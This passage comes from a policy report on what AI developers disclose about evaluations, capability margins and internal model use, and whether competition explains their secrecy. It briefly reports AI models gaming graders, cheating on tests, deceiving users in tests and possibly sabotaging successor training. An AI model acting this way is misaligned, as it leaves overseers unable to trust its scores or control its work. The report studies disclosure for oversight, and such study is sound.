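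Without a model's raw reasoning, safety readers can't check the developer's interpretation of it. For most readers, the developer can make up for much of this by reporting how often its monitors flagged the reasoning, what the monitors missed, and whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and by including excerpts from the worst cases. Someone outside the company still has to read enough complete traces to know whether the excerpts are representative.

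## Evaluation designs and test materials

A system card might report that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but a different prompt or a few more attempts could have changed that number a great deal. In WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Readers therefore need to know the settings to interpret the result, but some of them are the product of expensive work that a rival could reuse.

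### The parts of a test

A cybersecurity test might have 50 tasks, each requiring the model to break into a simulated server and find a hidden string of characters. The task set is the 50 servers with their deliberate flaws, and a rival that obtained it would not have to build its own. The prompts tell the model what to look for and what it may do. A rival could copy them in a minute, but copying them would save the rival only some trial and error.

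The tools might include a command line and a network scanner, which any rival already has. Scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools, can be more valuable. Scaffolding that helps a model work for hours without losing track of a task would also improve a commercial coding assistant.

Elicitation is everything a developer does to bring out a model's full ability, from allowing it ten attempts to giving it extra training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A technique that improves a model's performance in a safety test could also improve it in a product, so a developer has a fair case for keeping the details of how it works private.

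In this test, a line of code grades the answer by checking the string. A panel of experts or another model with a rubric may grade open-ended answers, and a rival could reuse the rubric. The human baseline is people's score on the same tasks. Paying experts to take a test is expensive, but their score is useful to a rival only if the rival runs the same test. A rival can't train on the final score but may learn from it how far ahead the developer is.

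### When a test can train a model

A rival that has a test's tasks, tools and grader can both repeat the test and use it as a reinforcement-learning environment to train its own model, much as DeepSeek trained R1. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that developers can use the same environment for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking or for collecting good solutions for a model to imitate. An employee of a start-up that sells environments estimated that customers wanted them for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

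A model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds. If every attempt fails, every score equals the group average, and DeepSeek's formula gives no attempt an advantage. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one said a developer might drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. A test that tracks a growing danger needs tasks in a similar range, because tasks that every model fails or every model passes can't distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The tests most informative about safety can therefore also be good training material.

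A rival would save little money. Barber and Denain put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 50 tasks would cost $10,000 to $100,000. Very complex software tasks are occasionally priced at $20,000 each, and 50 at that price would cost $1 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over a thousand times that amount, more than $1 billion, on environments over the following year.

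A good environment may be worth more than its price, though. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and developers need many rounds of testing to build a grader that prevents this. Developers can also reuse environments for later models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI does this with hundreds of replica websites it bought, often for about $20,000 each.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer that pays $4,000 for exclusive use of a task that would cost $1,000 without exclusivity must think that keeping it from rivals is worth at least $3,000. Some developers build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold a large collection of automatically graded coding tasks, but that reason does not extend to the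 number of tasks, what kind they were or how many attempts the model had.

### Contamination and dangerous content

A developer that worries about contamination is trying to keep test scores accurate, whichever model is being tested. Accidentally training on the answers may only raise a model's score, but a rival that deliberately trains in a published environment may make its model more capable. If a rival trained its model on a set of 50 hacking tasks, the model might learn some hacking, but its score on those tasks would no longer be good evidence of how much.

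Secrecy about whether contamination has happened makes the problem worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A developer could report the amount of overlap without giving a rival anything to train on.

Some test questions could help an attacker rather than a competitor. McCaslin and colleagues use an invented entry for a biology test to show how to redact such a question. They black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps. They keep the question's structure and state that about 600 words of protocol are missing and that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so a reader can still judge how demanding the test is.

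### What developers give away

OpenAI released Evals, a framework for writing and running tests, on the same day in March 2023 that it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4. It has since published more valuable material. HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health with grading rubrics written by doctors, which is close to the kind of specialist library a rival would want for reinforcement learning. But OpenAI published only 220 of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work. Withholding the rest protects against contamination as well as competitors, so OpenAI's reason for doing it is unclear.

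Anthropic has released the tools it uses to look for bad behaviour in its own models. In *Petri* (Anthropic, 2025), one model plays the user and invents a setting, such as a hospital or a bank, to see whether the model under test will deceive someone or evade oversight. Another model then scores the conversation on 36 dimensions. Anthropic published the code and 111 sets of instructions for the first model, many of them only a few sentences long, and *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios. A companion tool, described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), writes new scenarios from a description of the behaviour a researcher wants to measure, so it depends less on keeping a fixed list of questions secret. *Bloom* used the tool to reproduce a ranking of four Claude models from an Anthropic system card.

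Anthropic has used its evaluation tool Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral. Anthropic would probably not have done this if it thought the tool gave competitors much of an advantage.

But Petri and Bloom mainly test how a model behaves, and a rival that trained against them might get a better-behaved model without getting one that writes better code. Anthropic also stood to gain from releasing Petri, because its own model did well on it. In Petri's first published comparison of 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while models from Google, xAI and Moonshot deceived users at rates Anthropic called concerning. The releases are good evidence that behavioural tests have little competitive value, but much weaker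 evidence about the value of a large set of coding environments.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies gave each other access to released models through their ordinary developer interfaces, relaxed some external safety filters, and exchanged results before publishing them that August. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that required seeing it. OpenAI (2025) could quote Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic still displayed at the time.

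Each company ran its own tests, so neither had to hand over its software or graders, but every prompt went to the other company's servers. For its broadest test, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and OpenAI could in principle have read its own models' side of them and everything Anthropic's testing agent wrote. Both companies accepted that risk with a direct competitor, which suggests they didn't think the prompts were very valuable. They may have been more protective of the models. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a summary of a report by the technology site Techzine, Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

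### Reading a biology result

McCaslin and colleagues' invented entries include enough numbers to show which details matter. In one, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. In another, the model scores 47.3%. If both numbers came from the same test, a reader who saw only the threshold and the score would be reassured.

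Later in the sample results, however, better scaffolding raises the score to 52.6%. With more time and the best of five answers to each question, it reaches 63.7%, which is above the threshold, so the same model now requires further testing. A card that gave only the first score, without describing how hard the developer had tried to raise it, would have been accurate but badly misleading.

The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is correct is

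1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

A reader also needs to know who picks the best answer. In the sample entry, the developer picks the answer with the highest score, which an attacker without the answer key couldn't do, so the 63.7% may overstate the score an attacker would get from five attempts.

The developer gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% for the first score, based on ten runs. The standard deviation between runs was 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is about 5 points, roughly half the interval's width. The interval therefore seems to cover variation between runs but not variation from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as another sample entry does, and each answer were either right or wrong, the choice of questions would add an uncertainty of about 14 points either way. Readers need to know both the number of questions and the number of runs to see this.

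Readers need the human baseline to interpret the score. In the sample, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model at 63.7% is about level with them. If the card described the model only as "near expert level", readers wouldn't know whether the experts were virologists or biology students, or that there were only 15 of them.

Grader errors can also change a conclusion. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), Claude matched OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors. A developer can let readers judge the grader without publishing the rubric. In the sample entry, experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate at about 0.8 with the automatic ones.

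The source of the prompts and the length of the conversations also matter. OpenAI tested Claude with some conversations that its testers had originally designed to break OpenAI's own models, and it acknowledged that this made Claude's good results less surprising. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

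All of these details would fit on a page. A reader could still interpret the score if the developer withheld the other 47 questions, the answer key, the scaffolding code and the data for any extra training. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and tried to avoid asking for proprietary methods. Under their standard, developers would still report the number of questions, the grading process, the elicitation methods and the baseline.

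Elicitation remains the hardest part to report. "We fine-tuned the model" is too vague for a reader to judge whether the developer did it well, but the full method might help a rival. The developer can describe the type of data, the hours its staff spent and how many points each technique added to the score, though an outsider will need more detail to reproduce the result.

### The four questions for each part

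| | What a rival can do with it | Other routes to it | How long it stays valuable | What a safety reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Train on it, if it can grade the answers | Buy or build similar tasks | Until its models solve most of the tasks | Whether the tasks fit the danger, though a typical example helps |
| Prompts | Save some trial and error | Published tools such as Petri | Probably not long, as models change | Whether the wording helped or hindered the model |
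| Tools and scaffolding | Improve its own agents | Open-source frameworks | Until public versions are as good | What the model was able to do |
| Elicitation | Use the techniques in its products | Its own research, new staff | Perhaps months, as for other training methods | Whether the score understates the danger |
| Grader | Use it to score attempts in training | Build one, slowly | Until models learn to fool it | Whether the score is right |
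| Human baseline | Compare its own model, on the same tasks | Hire its own experts | As long as people use the test | What the score means |
| Score | Compare its own model | Test the released model | Until the next model | The result itself |

The task set, tools and grader are much more useful to a rival together than separately. A developer that wants outsiders to inspect its grading can publish the rubric and withhold most of the tasks. A rival would then have to write its own tasks before it could train on anything.

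## Capability margins, unreleased models and internal use

A benchmark score may change a rival's plans, even though the rival can't train a model on it. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million research project that would be worth $300 million if it worked. Its managers put the chance of success at 20%, which means an average loss of $40 million, so they turn it down. Then a competitor announces that it has tried the same approach and succeeded. If the news raises their estimate to 60%, they can expect to gain $80 million, and they go ahead, although they still have to work out the method themselves.

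Rivals can also learn from a published result where to spend their money and how far behind they are. Developers reveal this when they publish a capability margin, which is a model's lead over rival models or its distance from a danger threshold. They reveal more if the model isn't on sale yet, because competitors can't test it themselves.

### What o1 told OpenAI's rivals

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts.

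Two charts in the announcement were probably more useful to competitors than the scores. One plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the model used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, so a rival with spare chips had two promising ways to use them. OpenAI also gave smaller hints in its results from a programming olympiad. The model scored nearly 60 points more when its 50 submissions per problem were chosen carefully rather than at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose from 213 to 362 even without careful selection.

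Customers got only an early version, o1-preview, which solved 45% of the AIME problems. A competitor could have measured that itself soon after the release, but it needed the announcement to learn that OpenAI had an internal model that solved 74%.

Outsiders studied the o1 announcement closely. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* called its paragraphs about training somewhat generic and easy to gloss over, but considered the reported success of reinforcement learning a big deal. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5% on AIME. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

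OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other two models, but the dates also fit other explanations. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which it traces to a paper from May 2022. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Both Chinese companies may already have been far along in developing their models by September.

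Even if OpenAI did prompt them, the product may have mattered more than the announcement. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could see that o1-preview spent longer thinking and did better on hard problems, and some researchers trained their own models on its answers. The four months the rivals took after the announcement also don't show how much time it saved them. Without it, they might have needed another week or another two years. DeepSeek's internal records could help settle the question by showing whether the company moved chips to reinforcement learning in the weeks after 12 September or had already done so that summer.

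### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

A result that costs its publisher money by helping a competitor may be good or bad for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

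score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus the enmity between the teams. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

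Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number, provided the other team reasons in the same way. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. With any more, the laggard could overtake it by dropping all precautions. For a leader with a capability of 1.5, the results are:

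| | Rival's capability is 1.2 | Rival's capability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities | 70% | 0% |

So the same knowledge makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Over all possible pairs of teams, these effects nearly cancel out, but not fully, because a leader that has reached total safety gets no safer as its lead grows. The average chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when everyone's are public. If teams didn't know their own capabilities either, both would choose total safety.

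Making capabilities public can be safer when there is less enmity between teams and they differ less in skill. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. The leads in this case are too small for the limit on safety to matter. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead supports when capabilities are public, but increases a team's safety by only a third when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share more in races like this one and to keep more to themselves in others, though they warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

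The assumption that the best score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, the chance that the team with the better score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. When m is lower, luck matters more and cutting corners adds less to a team's chance of winning. A leader that can see a rival close behind therefore restores its precautions quickly as m falls, while teams that know only their own capabilities respond more slowly.

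Emery-Xu and colleagues had states in mind, and one of their examples comes from the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He offered no proof, but the US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles fast. By 1961, America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper suggests that America might not have raced if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. The example is awkward because they couldn't have proved a lead they didn't have. But it shows the risk in a capability claim that nobody can check, since accurate figures would have given America much less reason to hurry.

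AI companies compete repeatedly, unlike the teams in these race models. A company with the second-best AI model in March may have the best one in June, and it has customers in the meantime. This suggests that the race isn't very decisive, in which case publishing scores probably does little harm to safety. But if AI systems could soon do most AI research, a small lead might quickly become a large one. Figures on automated research may therefore be more dangerous to publish than ordinary benchmark scores, because competitors could conclude from them that the race is decisive and also learn who is winning.

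People may not behave as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the experimenters varied the maximum risk. Unsafe choices depended on who was ahead, not on the level of risk or participants' general attitude to risk. If executives behave the same way, news of a rival's lead could encourage corner-cutting more than a warning about danger discourages it. However, a game between two individuals is weak evidence about how a company with a board and lawyers would behave.

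### Publishing results without methods

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in their chips and data, and the leader has less room to slow down. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that developers can finish only six months after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-month lead would have to give up either the lead or the mechanism.

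Publishing capabilities lets outsiders see what is coming without handing over the tools in this way. They can then forecast the risks better and put more work into reducing them. But Bostrom calls the overall effect mixed, because in some models this knowledge also intensifies the race. He also points out that openness about capabilities would show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to take over a leading project. A company might therefore hide its progress from a government as much as from competitors. He is much more confident that developers should share safety techniques, as long as they don't reveal too much else.

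OpenAI published o1's capabilities and very little of its method. The charts of o1's accuracy against compute fall somewhere between the two, because rivals could learn from them that training a reasoning model was worth paying for, but not how to do it.

### Models at work inside the company

Developers now use their best models to write code, generate training data and run experiments, sometimes before customers can use them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should report about this use. It covers any model that does work shaping the company's own AI research or infrastructure, whether or not the public can use it too. The researchers worry that a faulty or compromised model could poison its successor's training data or plant weaknesses in the company's code.

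The paper sorts the disclosures into four categories and considers the risks of each.

| Category | What the developer would report | Competitive risk | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of internal computing | Reveals research strategy or a new training run, and may push rivals to speed up | Cost of frequent testing |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work unsupervised, how much of their work people review | Reveals proprietary workflows and new uses | Criticism of weak oversight |
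| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, scores on misalignment tests | None identified | Helps attackers or a misaligned model evade safeguards; embarrassment |
| Governance | Banned uses, staff rules, who has access | None identified | Embarrassment; less honest self-examination |

Charnock and colleagues identify a direct competitive risk in only two of the four categories. In the other two, the developer mainly risks helping attackers or embarrassing itself, so competition is a poor reason for withholding that information about internal use.

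Compute allocation is the clearest example of competitive risk. Suppose a developer reports that internal models' share of its compute rose from 10% to 30% in three months. A rival could infer that the models had become useful enough to justify taking capacity from customers, and might do the same. The paper recommends rounding or summarising such figures, or giving them only to regulators and to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. If disclosing a model's family might reveal a new training run, the developer could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay.

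The paper gives priority to four disclosures that it thinks would be very useful at little cost to the company:

1. which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
2. broadly how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
3. what safeguards it has for the internal models
4. what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

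Most of this list would be of little use to a competitor, but the difference in abilities is a capability margin. Charnock and colleagues defend including it by arguing that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies already cover such models, so the companies may have to explain the difference anyway. That suggests disclosure is feasible, but doesn't show that it would do the companies little harm. The word "broadly" matters more, because a statement that an internal model is much better at finding software flaws lets the public know what to worry about but gives a rival less than a full set of scores would.

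A rival could also learn a little about strategy from the share of code changes that experts review, since a falling share might mean that models are writing code faster than people can read it. But the rival would have trouble telling this apart from carelessness, and either explanation would matter to someone judging safety.

The paper acknowledges that openness about AI research could intensify the race, but considers the risk minimal because regulators and outside experts would have better oversight of the companies. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because a regulator in California can't prevent a competitor in another country from reading a public report and speeding up.

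### What Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered in 2026

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the model. The card gave detailed benchmark results and reported a large improvement in cybersecurity skills. In a separate risk report that April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, and that it had used the model widely in the later stages of its development. It also disclosed that it had stress-tested the model for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, which is useful safety information.

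A rival could infer little about Anthropic's lead from the productivity figure. If the fourfold gain applied to half the work on a project, the whole project would go only 1.6 times as fast. Research may also have to wait for chips, however quickly people write the code.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a trend that a competitor would find more informative, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By the company's ratings, Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also set a target of March 2028 for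 an automated AI researcher. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Most of these figures fall into the capabilities and usage categories, the two in which Charnock and colleagues see competitive risk. So both companies chose to publish the kind of information that could help rivals most. None of these figures gives the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviewed. That share would be more useful for judging safety and less useful to a rival.

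### Why publish a lead?

A company may have several reasons to publish results it could have hidden. Bostrom mentions recruitment, since researchers like to publish and build reputations, and the prestige of showing off an achievement. Publishing may also impress investors and customers, who may take silence as a sign that the company has fallen behind. If a company holds back a model because it is dangerous, it has to explain the danger to persuade anyone that this is the real reason. It may also have promised to report on such models, or want governments to prepare for what is coming.

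The race model also suggests a strategic motive. With an enmity of 1, the leader's chance of success equals its safety level. A leader with a capability of 1.5 would start with a 75% chance. Proving that its rival was only at 0.4 would raise that chance to 100%, but revealing that the rival was at 1.2 would lower it to 30%. A company that reasoned this way would publish large leads and keep quiet about small ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that states sometimes demonstrate a weapon to deter rivals.

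These motives would lead a company to publish different things. A company that wants to impress investors or frighten off competitors has little reason to report that its model cheated on a test, while one that is keeping a promise to report should publish bad results too, and should continue after it loses the lead. The 2026 figures don't show which motives mattered, partly because the same result can serve several of them. For example, a 26% share of research could impress an investor and alarm a legislator.

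Competition can also reduce openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make it harder for the public to debate the risks. So although the two companies were willing to publish in 2026, they may not continue if the race becomes closer or more decisive.

### Scores, thresholds, release plans and internal-use figures

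| | What a rival can do with it | Other routes to it | How long it stays valuable | What a safety reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a released model | See how far behind it is | Test the model | Hardly at all | The developer's own account of what the model can do |
| Scores of an unreleased model | Decide which approach to fund, and how urgently | Leaks, new staff | Until release, or until a rival matches it | Early warning of a dangerous ability |
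| Distance from a danger threshold | Make a rough guess at one ability | Test the model, if it is on sale | Until the next model | Whether stronger safeguards will soon be necessary |
| Release plans | Bring forward a launch, cut prices | Leaks, customers who are testing the model | Until release | Little, if the developer reports internal use separately |
| Internal-use figures | Decide how much computing to give its own research models | New staff, its own experience | Perhaps months | Whether people still check the work |

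Competition is a weak reason to withhold a released model's scores, because any rival can buy access and run the tests. Scores for an unreleased model are more sensitive, especially if they show that a new approach works. If the approach has made the model much better at something dangerous, people who defend against that danger need to know. A developer can tell them the size of the improvement without plotting it against compute.

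Developers publish their capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, so rivals already know them. When a developer says a model is just below a threshold, competitors learn little about how to build a better model, but everyone else gets a warning that the next update may cross it.

Readers concerned with safety need to know when a company starts using a more capable model internally, but they rarely need a release date. The company can tell them about the internal use without saying when, or whether, it will release the model.

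It is harder to give safety readers useful figures on internal use without also helping rivals, because both want the trend. If a developer reported only that internal models used between 10% and 50% of its computing, neither rivals nor members of the public looking for signs that research was speeding up would see a rise from 10% to 30%. The developer can give regulators the exact figures in the confidential reports that some laws require. For everyone else, it could publish the trend a few months late but report immediately how much of the models' work people still review.

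## Whether competition explains what developers withhold

If developers withheld information only to protect themselves from rivals, they would publish nearly everything that rivals can't use. A developer would hide its filtering rules and exact training compute, but report how often its safeguards failed and how many test questions appeared in its training data. Companies in similar positions would hide similar things, and none would hide facts its competitors already knew.

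The best evidence on whether developers behave like this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published three times since 2023. (Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many uses. The term covers image generators as well as language models.)

### How the Index works

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 items of information about their flagship models, giving a point for each item a company disclosed in enough detail. Thirty-four items concern inputs such as data, compute and money, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and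 agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest a score or disclose more, which raised scores by nearly 10 points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. At the bottom were the French developer Mistral with 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney with 14 each. (The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit its average of 40.69.)

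The average was 58 in 2024. The drop is weak evidence of a sharp turn towards secrecy, because the researchers had introduced 55 new items, left only nine unchanged and made several harder to satisfy. The scores also partly reflect a company's willingness to report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. The answers to individual items are therefore better evidence of motive than the totals.

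### What rivals could use

On average, companies disclosed 27% of the items about inputs, 46% of those about the model and 49% of those about what happens after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for inputs, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies withhold information because of competition, since most of what a rival would want to copy is among the inputs. But competition is a worse predictor of which individual items companies disclose.

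| Information | Use to a rival | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | Judge the developer's efficiency | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | Judge its budget | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | Save some work on its own tests | 2 |
| Plans for coming models and features | Time its own launches | 9 |
| Results of capability tests | See how far behind it is | 12 |
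| Results of risk tests, at release | Very little | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | Very little | 3 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risk | Hire the same people | 5 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Almost nothing | 0 |

Fear of rivals could explain why so few companies disclosed their compute or costs, but not why nine published their plans, which competitors would like to know, while only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that companies report capability results more often than risk results because good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits.

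That gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers marked risk results more strictly. A company could earn the capability point with incomplete results for several abilities, but for the risk point it needed figures for most of the risks it had listed. As Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* explains, Google published risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed the point because it gave no separate figures for its six categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment. Stricter marking doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored no points on any of the five risk items.

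OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards, more than Writer in both categories. Both were among the most secretive companies about inputs but among the most open about risks and safeguards, as we would expect if competition were their main reason for secrecy. xAI was just as secretive about inputs but earned no points for risks or safeguards. Competition is a poor explanation for those zeros, since OpenAI and Anthropic had at least as much to lose and published more.

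### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 54 items on which it earned no point, calling the information "proprietary" and citing "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Like OpenAI's reasons for its omissions from the GPT-4 report, this explanation doesn't distinguish one item from another.

Google's answers were more specific. It missed 26 of the 34 points for inputs, and its answers on those items fall into five groups.

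| Google's answer | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would help competitors | 3 | Training compute, cost of the model |
| Disclosure would help attackers | 5 | Public datasets, suppliers of human-written data |
| No standard way to measure it | 3 | Energy, carbon, water |
| No reason given | 6 | Amount of data, mix of languages, licensed sources |
| Partial answer | 9 | Type of chip, but not how many |

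Google mentioned competitors for only three of the 26. It said that a cost figure could expose its research investments and product roadmaps. That worry is reasonable for a detailed budget, but much less so for a total rounded to one significant figure, which was the precision the researchers asked for. Competition may also be the reason for some of the six items that Google refused without explanation, such as the amount of data.

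The argument about attackers is partly sound, because someone who knew that Google trained on a particular website could plant harmful text there. But Google also cited security when asked whether any independent outsider had direct access to the data, and naming an auditor wouldn't show an attacker which website to poison.

Google's answers on energy and carbon are also weak. It said there was no standard method for measuring what training uses, but in August 2025 it published its own method for estimating the environmental impact of running its models. It could have done the same for training and explained the uncertainty.

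Some answers look copied from one question to another. When the researchers asked how much time and compute the model needs for a given task on given hardware, Google repeated its warning that competitors could combine FLOP and parameter counts. Amazon partly answered the same question with third-party measurements of its Nova Premier model, which took 0.9 seconds to begin a response and then produced 63 tokens a second. Gemini's customers can also time its responses, so at least that part of the answer was not secret.

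Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose 33 items. Its answers about inputs in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* give no reasons and usually just state that it does not disclose the information. Amazon withheld the pay and location of its data workers, the amount of water used in training, the name of its web crawler (the program that collects pages), and how website owners can block the crawler. A competitor would gain almost nothing from the crawler's name, and Google publishes the names of its own crawlers. Publishers who don't want Amazon to train on their work need this information.

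Amazon published prompts for 12 of the 16 benchmarks it reported for Nova Premier. It did not earn the point for reproducible tests because it published no code and left out the prompts for the other four benchmarks. So it disclosed something at least slightly useful to a rival while withholding the name of its crawler.

Seven other companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the Index. Wan and colleagues report three of the explanations they received from companies that didn't participate, and none concerns competitors. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses.

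### What companies stopped publishing

In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its flagship model. A year later, it did not disclose the compute, electricity use or carbon emissions for a newer model, and instead mentioned its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

AI21 may have worried that competitors could use its energy figures to make a rough estimate of its compute. The Index's sample answer assumes that training on Nvidia's A100 chips yields 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per megawatt-hour. Applied to AI21's energy figures, that gives 2.1 to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is roughly four times the real number, but it would still give a rival the approximate order of magnitude. However, AI21 didn't give competition as its reason, and it had published the same figures for the earlier model without reporting any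 harm.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Competitors had known about the relationship since at least 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 paper mentioned a Microsoft cluster. OpenAI may have wanted to hide newer suppliers, but it could have done that and still named Microsoft. It also became less open about how it deals with users who break its rules. The GPT-4 system card described human reviewers, automatic detection, warnings, suspensions and bans, while the o3 system card said far less. Enforcement details might help someone evade the rules, but they wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

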